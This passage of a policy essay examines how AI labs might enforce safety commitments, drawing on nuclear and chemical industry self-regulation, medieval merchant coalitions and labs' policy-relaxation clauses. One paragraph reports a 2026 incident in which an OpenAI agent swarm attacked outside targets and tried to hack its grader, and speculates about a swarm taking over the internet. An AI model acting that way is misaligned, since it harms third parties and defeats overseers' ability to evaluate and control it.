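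It is unclear how much these retreats hurt the labs. A customer who objected to one lab's change of policy would have had trouble finding a leading lab that hadn't made a similar change. Failing the Index didn't keep companies out of later safety agreements. xAI signed the White House Accord less than three months afterwards, and Mistral joined the Paris Call in November.

A lab that gives up a restriction may lose some of the people who valued that restriction, but it can also gain a large new customer. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each banned military uses of their models, had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, and were now seeking defence partnerships.

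The share-price method is little help in measuring reputational losses at AI labs. A lab without publicly traded shares has no daily price to study. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn so much from advertising that a lapse in an AI team might not affect their share price noticeably. Armour and colleagues also found that reputational losses were proportionally smaller for larger firms.

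Counts of users and staff would be more informative, provided researchers compared them with suitable baselines. A burst of cancelled subscriptions after a scandal could reflect a rival's new model, so researchers should compare it with cancellations at other labs in the same weeks. They should continue the comparison for several months, because customers who leave in anger may return for the next release. For staff, a few well-known resignations are weak evidence. Researchers should instead measure how far the resignation rate rose above its usual level and above the rate at other labs, after allowing for pay and for when employees could sell their shares.

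### Whether recruits reward safety

Employees may well care more than customers do about harm to strangers. They understand the technology, some of them can see a breach from the inside, and many could find a job at another lab. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were evidently worried about the race they were in. But signing a statement is much easier than resigning, and an employee with valuable shares in a lab has a strong reason to stay.

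Amodei believes that this pressure already works. In his November essay, he described a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to adopt it. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some practice it was known for. When such candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

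The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab that loses several of them for the same reason has an incentive to respond. A complaint is also more convincing from somebody who has just turned down a job over it than from somebody who has given up nothing.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the interviewer suggested that a cynic might call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied that after Anthropic became the first lab to publish an if-then safety policy, which it called a responsible scaling policy, the other companies all followed within a few months. He also said that just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure about safety. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

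Anthropic's delay is decent evidence that it would give up money for safety, at least when the company was small, but doesn't show that rivals feel any pressure to do the same. The spread of scaling policies is better evidence of that pressure, although recruits weren't its only possible source. Governments were also asking for such policies, and the Seoul pledge required its signatories to publish them.

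Amodei's evidence is also limited because he asks the candidates who accept Anthropic's offers. People who chose a rival because it paid better or moved faster may be telling Anthropic so, which would create pressure in the opposite direction. He gives no figures for either group.

Even if he is right, the mechanism may be better at getting labs to adopt a practice than at getting them to keep it. A candidate with two offers can easily choose the more careful lab. Two years later, leaving is much harder because the same person has colleagues, a half-finished project and shares. A lab could therefore announce a policy when it needs recruits and weaken it once they have settled in. The pause commitments at least fit this pattern, since the leading labs, including Anthropic, first adopted policies of this kind and then, in the view of the Index's reviewers, weakened them.

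Hiring records and survey experiments would help test Amodei's account. Labs know which candidates turned them down, and often why. If the labs that lost the most candidates over a rival's safety practice were also the first to copy it, his explanation would look much stronger than one based on government pressure. Researchers could also ask AI engineers to choose between hypothetical jobs with randomly varied pay and safety practices, to find out how much salary they would give up to work at a more careful lab.

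That figure would fit into Klein and Leffler's condition. Suppose a lab that broke a promise had to pay its researchers 5% more from then on. On a research payroll of $2 billion a year, this would cost $100 million annually, or about $1 billion in present value at an interest rate of 10%. A lab might accept even that cost for a few months' lead.

The most direct test would be to track hiring at a lab that had used a practice to attract recruits and then dropped it. Anthropic's weaker pause commitment is an obvious case to study. If more candidates turned the company down and cited the change as their reason, recruits would be enforcing the promise as well as rewarding it. If hiring went on as before, other labs would learn that they could weaken their own commitments without hurting recruitment.

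## Shared reputation: safety programmes in the nuclear and chemical industries

A company that harms strangers may lose few of its own customers, but the harm can frighten people away from a whole industry. If the public can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at the worst firm damages all their reputations. Each firm then has a selfish reason to care how its rivals behave, which is useful to a group with no outside enforcer.

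In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) call this shared good name a "reputation commons" because one firm can spoil it for everyone, as with a shared fishing ground. They collected examples from earlier research. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in a group of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Governments also sometimes treat an industry as a single offender. The US government couldn't work out which firms had contributed to the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the clean-up.

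### Policing the others or relying on them

A shared reputation weakens each firm's own reason to be careful. Suppose a serious accident at any one of ten firms costs each of the ten $100 million in lost business. One firm could spend $20 million to lower its own chance of an accident by five percentage points. This would save the industry $50 million on average, but only $5 million of that would go to the firm itself, so it would not spend the money. If customers blamed only the firm responsible, and it bore the whole $1 billion loss, the same precaution would save it $50 million on average and be well worth taking.

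It also gives the other nine a reason to step in. If they could inspect the tenth firm and make it take the precaution for $9 million in total, each would pay $1 million and save $5 million. But no firm would pay the whole $9 million alone, and each would do best if the other eight paid. They need an organisation that spreads the cost and has some way to get a reluctant firm to act.

The American nuclear and chemical industries each built such an organisation after a disaster, with very different results.

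### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran the country's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that an event at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of the institute, quotes this remark. It draws on well over a hundred interviews and concludes that INPO had become a powerful force for change.

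INPO inspected plants with teams that included people from other utilities, who knew what a well-run control room looked like. It gave each plant an overall rating, with 5 the lowest. The public didn't see the ratings, but INPO's president showed them to the industry's chief executives at closed meetings. A bad rating embarrassed a chief executive in front of peers who understood it and whose own companies would suffer if the plant had an accident.

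#### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin, passed the letter on to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator (Austin, 1988).

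In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low" and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive that November.

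On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after six General Electric engineers reported that operators had been sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make its control rooms more professional, and they had first told the company's managers, without success. In the company's interviews, staff later described operators playing video games, having rubber band fights and, on one occasion, all sleeping in the control room at once. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it had lost reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It blamed managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

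INPO had trouble finding out what had happened because the company refused to hand over its interview records. After Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know", the company let one INPO manager read them at its headquarters. Like the sugar refiners' trade association, INPO could inspect a member only as far as the member allowed.

In September 1987, INPO rated the plant 5 again. In January, Pate went over the chief executive's head with a letter. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's headquarters for it. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, but that apparently nobody at headquarters had faced any consequences.

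Pate also asked the company to send copies to the NRC, the other utilities that owned shares of the plant, and the plant's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer already required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, so a poor evaluation could reach a company that had a financial interest in the plant's safety and could refuse to insure it.

When he forwarded the letter to the NRC, Austin said it raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management. He resigned on 3 February 1988, after the letter became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). INPO's criticism probably hastened his departure, though two of the company's reactors had also been idle for ten months by then.

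#### How much depended on the regulator

INPO recognised the problems at Peach Bottom 27 months before the NRC shut the plant down, but in that time its private pressure achieved, at best, a temporary one-category improvement in the plant's rating. INPO took its most forceful step only after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. Peer pressure alone had not worked against a chief executive who was willing to be embarrassed.

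King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that Rees himself described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Every utility knew that INPO could do this, though it seldom did.

The regulator wasn't enough by itself either. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the utilities created INPO after NRC regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had criticised the management for almost a year before outsiders told the agency about the sleeping operators.

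The two bodies also had reasons to keep some distance. In September 1989, INPO complained that the NRC was using figures on plants' performance inappropriately, as Taylor (1989) records in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. A utility has less reason to be frank with its peers if it expects the regulator to use the same figures against it.

Nobody can say precisely how much safer INPO made the industry. Researchers studying the chemical industry have pointed out that when nearly all the firms in an industry join a programme at the same time, there are no non-members to compare them with. Rees's interviews are better evidence of how INPO worked than of how many accidents it prevented.

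### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In the United States, the share of the public with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. One Dow executive said that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident.

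The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours, but didn't specify results. The pollution code required a continuing reduction in waste without saying how much. King and Lenox observe that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

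Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check the assessment. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. US plants have to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

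Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen", because a poor performer could join, look the same as a good one and attract less scrutiny.

King and Lenox's finding that members improved more slowly than non-members was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test had little data to draw on, because it relied on firms that joined or left during the period. But none of their tests showed that membership made firms improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so non-members were improving without the programme.

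Members are hard to compare with non-members because firms choose whether to join. If dirty firms join because they find it hard to clean up, they will improve slowly whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at the other plants each firm owned. Suppose Dow joins Responsible Care because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. If such plants do worse than similar plants outside the programme, self-selection is a much less likely explanation.

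Among 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it reduce pollution in Louisiana. If it does help, the estimate probably makes membership look better than it was, so that wouldn't easily explain the result. The size of the effect is less certain. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample. It also found no reduction on average, with increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in several versions of the analysis.

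#### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two economists got a much more favourable result when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction avoided losses of $180 million a year.

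The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than four, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But it makes sense that the programme would do more about accidents than about routine pollution. An explosion makes the news and reminds people of Bhopal, while slightly higher emissions usually don't. Members may have policed the behaviour that threatened their shared reputation and paid less attention to routine pollution.

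#### What happened to the shared reputation

Barnett and King measured this shared reputation by tracking the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, for five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, it cost them almost nothing.

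Investors became calmer mainly about accidents at member firms. Barnett and King think this was because members had told the public more about their plants before accidents and coordinated their response to them. Members had given thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. Other changes over those years could also explain why investors became calmer, though fading memories of Bhopal didn't account for it in Barnett and King's tests.

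Non-members gained as much from this as members, since an accident at a member's plant no longer hurt their shares either. They were free riders, because they got this benefit without having to follow the codes.

The association had repaired the industry's reputation without getting its members to pollute less, a possibility King and Lenox had warned of. Unlike fishermen who share a lake and have to leave some fish in it, a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what people think without fixing the underlying problem.

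#### What certification changed

The programme later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the reply to its critics quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

Critics had wanted this reform, but it seems to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.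 Neither result rules out a small benefit.

One likely reason is that an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether a company has the right procedures. A plant can have excellent procedures for reducing waste and still produce a lot of it. The White House Accord's outside auditor could likewise approve good procedures and miss poor results.

### Why the two programmes differed

| | Nuclear: INPO | Chemical: Responsible Care before 2002 |
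|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visits by INPO staff and people from other utilities | Companies assessed themselves |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives, bad reports to the insurer and, rarely, to the regulator | Offers of help and gentle pressure |
| Members | A small group of utilities, all running reactors | About 180 firms with varied products, and many more firms outside |
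| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Strong |
| Outside threat | A regulator that could close a plant | Public distrust and the prospect of stricter laws |

Two cases that differ in five ways can't show which difference mattered most. The certification studies suggest that adding outside checks isn't enough if companies that do badly face few consequences. Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the studies above, argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have impartial checks and borrow coercive power from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. What happened at Peach Bottom fits that view well.

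Weak competition among utilities probably helped INPO more than people realise. Utilities rarely competed for customers, so one that taught another how to run its control room lost almost nothing, whereas a chemical company that helped a rival cut its costs might lose business.

### Whether AI labs share a reputation

Like the nuclear utilities, frontier labs are few and have similar products. But they compete even harder than chemical companies do, and no American regulator has the established power to shut down a lab that the NRC has over nuclear plants. The labs' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, is closer to the early Responsible Care than to INPO. Thomas notes that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. In April 2026 its members included every major frontier lab except xAI.

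The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked outside targets in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group and the swarm trying to hack the system that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

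Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them", though a rival could have presented the incident as OpenAI's problem. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This is very similar to what INPO's founding chairman said. The White House Accord's clause against hacking also covers companies that had not disclosed incidents, including Nvidia, which doesn't run a frontier lab.

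Regulators also looked at more than one company. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and by early December the European Commission was reportedly planning formal investigations of the same two companies. But both companies had disclosed incidents of their own, so these inquiries are weak evidence of a shared reputation. The evidence would be stronger if a lab with no incident of its own were investigated, or lost customers, because of another lab's incident.

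The utilities feared that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident, whereas Amodei feared the accident itself. His argument would be just as good if the public had never heard of OpenAI's agents. Another explanation for the Accord is that the president of the United States was there to sign it with the other signatories.

Anthropic has in one respect been trying to escape the reputation it shares with other labs. Amodei's "race to the top" works only if customers and recruits can tell a careful lab from its rivals. If they can, a rival's accident may bring the careful lab business. Labs that distinguish themselves this way therefore have more reason to be careful but less reason to police others.

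So far, the labs have behaved more like companies that share a danger than companies that share a reputation. They have endorsed common standards, and some have given outside evaluators access, but they haven't built a rating system like INPO's that would let each chief executive compare their lab's safety with the others'. After the next incident, researchers could use Barnett and King's method to help determine whether the labs share a reputation, by checking whether business customers became warier of every lab or only of the one at fault.

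The chemical industry's record suggests that labs with a shared reputation would have good reason to prevent another public break-in by an agent, but much less reason to report an oversized training run that nobody outside had noticed.

#### An insurer for the labs

The labs could copy the insurer's role at Peach Bottom. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several problems that insurance might reduce, including the damage an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation. He proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the labs it covers. It could demand inspections and spread the cost over all the labs. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but he doesn't think the market would produce this insurer unaided, and he wants the government to require labs to buy the cover.

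The price of insurance probably wouldn't make a lab much more careful. Thomas points out that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, and the government covers losses above that. Suppose an AI lab had a policy of that size and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Halving the risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million, so the lab could expect a discount of about that much. The insurer could help more by insisting on seeing inspection reports, particularly if it could pass a bad one to the other labs.

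## Punishment by the other members

An insurer could pass one lab's bad inspection report to the other labs, but the report would matter only if they acted on it. The lab harmed by the breach could retaliate alone, but that is often a weak threat.

Suppose six labs each share research with the other five, and each of these relationships is worth 10 to a lab in present value. One lab can gain 30 by misusing research a partner gave it. If only that partner cuts it off, the cheater loses 10 and comes out 20 ahead. If all five cut it off, it loses 50. The threat of being cut off still deters cheating if four of the five partners take part, but not if only two do.

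Labs that weren't involved in a breach have to hear about it and agree that it was one. They also need a reason to join the punishment, because each lab that joins gives up a relationship worth 10 over a wrong done to someone else.

### The Maghribi traders

Economists' favourite example of a group that managed this is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Cairo could save himself a voyage by having another trader sell his goods in Palermo. But the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to check.

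The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 and 1993 that the traders solved this problem as a group, which he called a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. If a cheater later hired an agent, that agent could cheat him without damaging his own reputation.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) argues that a merchant has a selfish reason to turn down a capable agent who has cheated only other merchants. An agent with a bad reputation has less to lose by cheating again, so he is more expensive to keep honest.

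Suppose an agent can steal 10 in any year and has a discount factor of 0.9. His job also has a 20% chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to his conduct. If he has a good reputation, he finds another job at once, so by stealing he would give up his extra pay as an agent for the rest of his career. An extra 1.11 a year is enough to keep him honest. A known cheater whom nobody else will hire has only his present job to lose, so he needs an extra 3.89 a year. Even a merchant who doesn't care about the earlier victim therefore saves money by shunning the cheater.

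This works only if merchants expect each other to shun cheaters. If they expect only the victim to respond, a cheater can find another job as easily as anyone, so nobody has a reason to avoid him. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected everyone to shun a cheater, while merchants in twelfth-century Genoa came closer to expecting only the victim to respond and relied more on courts.

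The letters contain evidence of shunning. When people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and he later wrote that nobody would go into business with him. In another case, a merchant in Egypt accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money stopped paying him.

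#### Whether the group or the courts did the punishing

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Traders who cooperated informally often had formal partnerships as well. Edwards and Ogilvie thought none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. In the version published in 2012, they accepted that a web of trusted associates had helped to enforce agreements, but said it had no clear membership and wasn't exclusive.

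Some of the dispute is about the meaning of single words. Abūn cursed whoever had written about him on the basis of something heard in a "court". Edwards and Ogilvie took this to mean a court of law, which would make his disgrace partly a legal matter. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather.

Edwards and Ogilvie also disagreed with Greif about the Tunisian agent. They argued that the unpaid debts belonged to the estate of the agent's father and that the case showed the legal system enforcing an agreement. Greif answered that the merchant had already gone to court several times without success and was now threatening to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the agent had done.

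Greif never denied that the traders used courts. He thinks courts mainly settled accounts, registered agreements and made misconduct public, and that agents stayed honest mostly because they feared losing business. By his count, the studies his critics cite contain only four lawsuits about agents in total, none of them in a Muslim court. About 15% of the letters' content discusses other traders' behaviour, so news of a breach could spread.

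Both sides accept that the traders relied on reputation and on courts, but they disagree about which mattered more. A harder question for Greif's account is whether the group could exclude anyone. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reports the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that there is no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so. But Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also argued that the community used its power over reputations to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif described.

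Bernstein drew on about 200 of the letters and offered a compromise. Traders in each port knew each other well, and a few had close ties to other ports. News could have travelled through these ties widely enough for traders to punish cheats without a coalition or a membership list.

A few frontier labs whose staff know each other could probably spread news at least as well as the traders did. The traders are weaker evidence that labs could do without courts, since they always had courts to fall back on. Abūn's case is also a warning about false accusations. Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, says Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

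### Embargoes and the merchants who break them

A merchant saves money by shunning a dishonest agent. Many other punishments leave the punisher worse off, so the group also has to discipline members who won't carry them out. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that this was an important job of medieval merchant guilds.

A ruler could promise foreign merchants safety and then rob them when they arrived. A robbed merchant could refuse to come back, but a busy trading city would lose little without him. Suppose a city has 100 merchants. The first adds 10 a year to its tax revenue, the second adds 9.9, and so on down to 0.1 for the last. Losing any one merchant then costs the city 0.1 a year, while losing all of them costs 505.

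Merchants sometimes managed an embargo without a guild. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a tariff of 10% when Islamic law allowed 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and a year later he removed the extra charge. This embargo was easy because he had overcharged the whole group. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains that a ruler could also rob some merchants and leave the rest alone. As merchants left, each one who remained was worth more to the ruler and could expect better treatment, so those he hadn't robbed had a reason to stay.

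An embargo creates the same temptation on a larger scale. In an empty port, the first merchant to return is worth 10 a year to the city, a hundred times as much as the hundredth merchant was, so the city has good reason to offer him special terms and to keep its word. When German towns stopped trading with Bruges in 1358, Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, one of the towns in the embargo, but Cologne turned them down.

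#### How guilds disciplined their members

Guilds could punish merchants who gave in to such offers. A local guild usually controlled valuable trading privileges in its home town and could take them away from a member who ignored an embargo. Flemish rules of 1240 barred a merchant who traded with a banned town from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and fined anyone who broke that ostracism 5 shillings.

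Genoa took its embargoes seriously too. In 1343, during its embargo against the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant fell ill on the way to China and came home through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the merchant because he had been forced to take that route and had carried no merchandise.

Merchants also had to agree on what counted as an abuse, because an embargo is weak if only the victims and their friends think it is justified. In 1261, Flemish merchants who bought English wool agreed to boycott any seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. They appointed one man in each of their five towns to judge complaints and try to persuade the wrongdoer to make amends before a boycott began.

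Bruges seems to have noticed which groups of foreign merchants could control their members. In 1280, the German merchants and most of the other foreign traders moved their business to another town. After they all returned, Bruges respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants outside the city. By 1307 the German towns had learned to act together. They imposed an embargo without the other foreigners, and Bruges kept to the agreements that followed.

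#### Another explanation for loyal merchants

In *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), the economists von der Fehr and Harbord doubt that punishing members did much to enforce embargoes. Their main example is Bremen, which the other German towns expelled after it refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284. Bremen's merchants traded successfully without them for the next 74 years.

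Von der Fehr and Harbord think embargoes held because guilds demanded compensation before trade could resume. A city could get all its merchants back by paying, so it had little reason to protect the few who broke the embargo and did better to rob them before settling with the guild. Merchants who understood this stayed away without anyone forcing them to.

If von der Fehr and Harbord are right, labs might sustain a boycott more easily by telling the guilty lab exactly what it must do to end it. But a group that can sustain a boycott can also use that power for its own profit. Ogilvie, who disputes Greif's account of the Maghribis, argues that merchant guilds were mainly monopolies that enriched their members and the rulers who favoured them.

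### Why a victim might keep quiet

Someone has to report a breach before the others can punish it. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) showed that permanent ostracism can take away the victim's reason to report it.

In a hypothetical example, three labs, A, B and C, work in pairs. Each pair works on a joint project every quarter, meets at a different time from the other pairs, and chooses how much to put at stake. With a stake of x, an honest partner earns x per quarter, and one that cheats earns an extra x² once. At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, future earnings from one relationship are worth 9x today.

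If only the victim responds, a cheater loses 9x, so the labs can't safely stake more than 9. They can stake 18 if the third lab always hears about the cheating in time and also shuns the cheater forever, because the cheater then loses about twice as much.

Now suppose C cheats A, and A is about to work with B, who hasn't heard. A has two choices:

- If A tells B, both shun C forever. Only two labs are left, so they have to reduce their stake to 9. A earns 9 now and can expect a future worth 81, or 90 in total.
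- If A says nothing, B still stakes 18. A can cheat B and take 342 at once. It loses B as a partner, but it is far better off.

A would rather report than cheat only if the original stake was no more than 9, the most that two labs could have sustained without the third. Ali and Miller proved more generally that if the group permanently ostracizes guilty players and victims can choose what to reveal, no two partners can cooperate more than they could by relying only on each other.

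Forgiveness can help because the honest members don't lose the guilty one permanently. If C is due to return after four quarters, A's future with C keeps about two thirds of its value. A and B then have more to protect and don't have to reduce their cooperation as much, so A gains less by hiding the truth. Ali and Miller found that temporary ostracism can support more cooperation than partners could achieve alone.

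Ali and Miller's result against permanent ostracism has limits. Their online appendix includes an example, with time divided into fixed periods, in which permanent ostracism does better than partners acting alone. The appendix also shows that permanent ostracism is efficient if communication is mechanical, meaning players have no choice but to reveal the whole truth.

A lab that discovers a rival's secret training run is in much the same position as A. It can report the run and probably see the agreement collapse, or it can start a secret run of its own while the others still hold back. An evaluator working inside the rival has no models to train, so its reports would be closer to the mechanical kind. This is a good reason to have monitors report breaches directly to every member instead of relying on the labs to inform on each other.

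### What labs could do to one another

The mildest punishment would be to stop sharing safety research with a lab in breach, or to stop warning it about hackers and newly discovered flaws. The other labs could do this overnight and reverse it just as quickly. But it would make the least trustworthy lab less safe, and criminals whom the other labs had blocked could move to the one that no longer received warnings.

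Labs could also refuse joint work, such as testing each other's models or writing common standards. Refusing to do business would hurt more. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, and a supplier in that position could slow a customer's training by withholding it. But the supplier would lose the revenue, and a competitor could take over the contract on good terms, like the merchants Bruges tried to tempt. Antitrust law may also forbid labs from agreeing to such a refusal.

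Public criticism is easier to carry out, but people expect companies to criticize their competitors. A complaint from one lab is therefore weak evidence unless an evaluator's findings support it.

None of these measures stops the cheater from racing ahead. In the earlier example, a lab earned 3 per quarter by complying and 5 by breaching while its rival complied. If the others keep complying and only withdraw their help, the cheater still gains an extra 2 every quarter. Suppose they take two quarters to respond and the discount factor is 0.9. To deter the breach, their help would have to be worth about 2.5 per quarter to the cheater, or about four fifths of what a compliant lab earns. Frontier labs surely don't depend on their competitors that much.

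These milder penalties could still deter labs from breaking smaller promises, such as letting evaluators in or reporting incidents on time, because a lab gains less by breaking them. To deter a large secret training run, the other labs would probably have to threaten to stop keeping their own commitments.

### Clauses that let a lab relax when a rival does

Some labs have put a version of this threat into their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

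Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one lab adopted them. Google's own adoption of the framework's measures could depend on whether other developers did something similar.

Anthropic's older policy had a clause similar to OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every lab should do, and made the company's willingness to delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. Labs rewrite these policies often, so these terms may have changed since.

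#### Whether the clauses deter anyone

These clauses work poorly as threats. They can apply to any developer, including one that never promised anything. They also allow a lab to respond without requiring it to, so a rival can't be sure that it will. And because OpenAI could relax its safeguards only if doing so made little difference to the overall risk, its response wouldn't deter a rival much.

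The clauses might do a little to deter a lab from breaking its commitments in order to win customers. Suppose a lab wants to drop a safeguard that annoys its users. If its rivals can then drop theirs too, it may gain customers for only a few weeks. This deters a breach only if the lab wants a competitive advantage. A lab that simply wants to save money on safety would be pleased to see the others follow.

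#### How relaxation spreads

The clauses could easily cause one lab's breach to spread to others. Suppose one lab's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack each year, and five other labs each have a safeguard whose removal would add one percentage point. Each of the five can reasonably argue that one point is small compared with ten, but if they all remove their safeguards, the chance rises to about 15%.

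OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit the damage. If every lab made that promise, the others would be at least slightly safer than the worst one. But whenever the worst lab cut its safeguards further, the others could cut theirs too.

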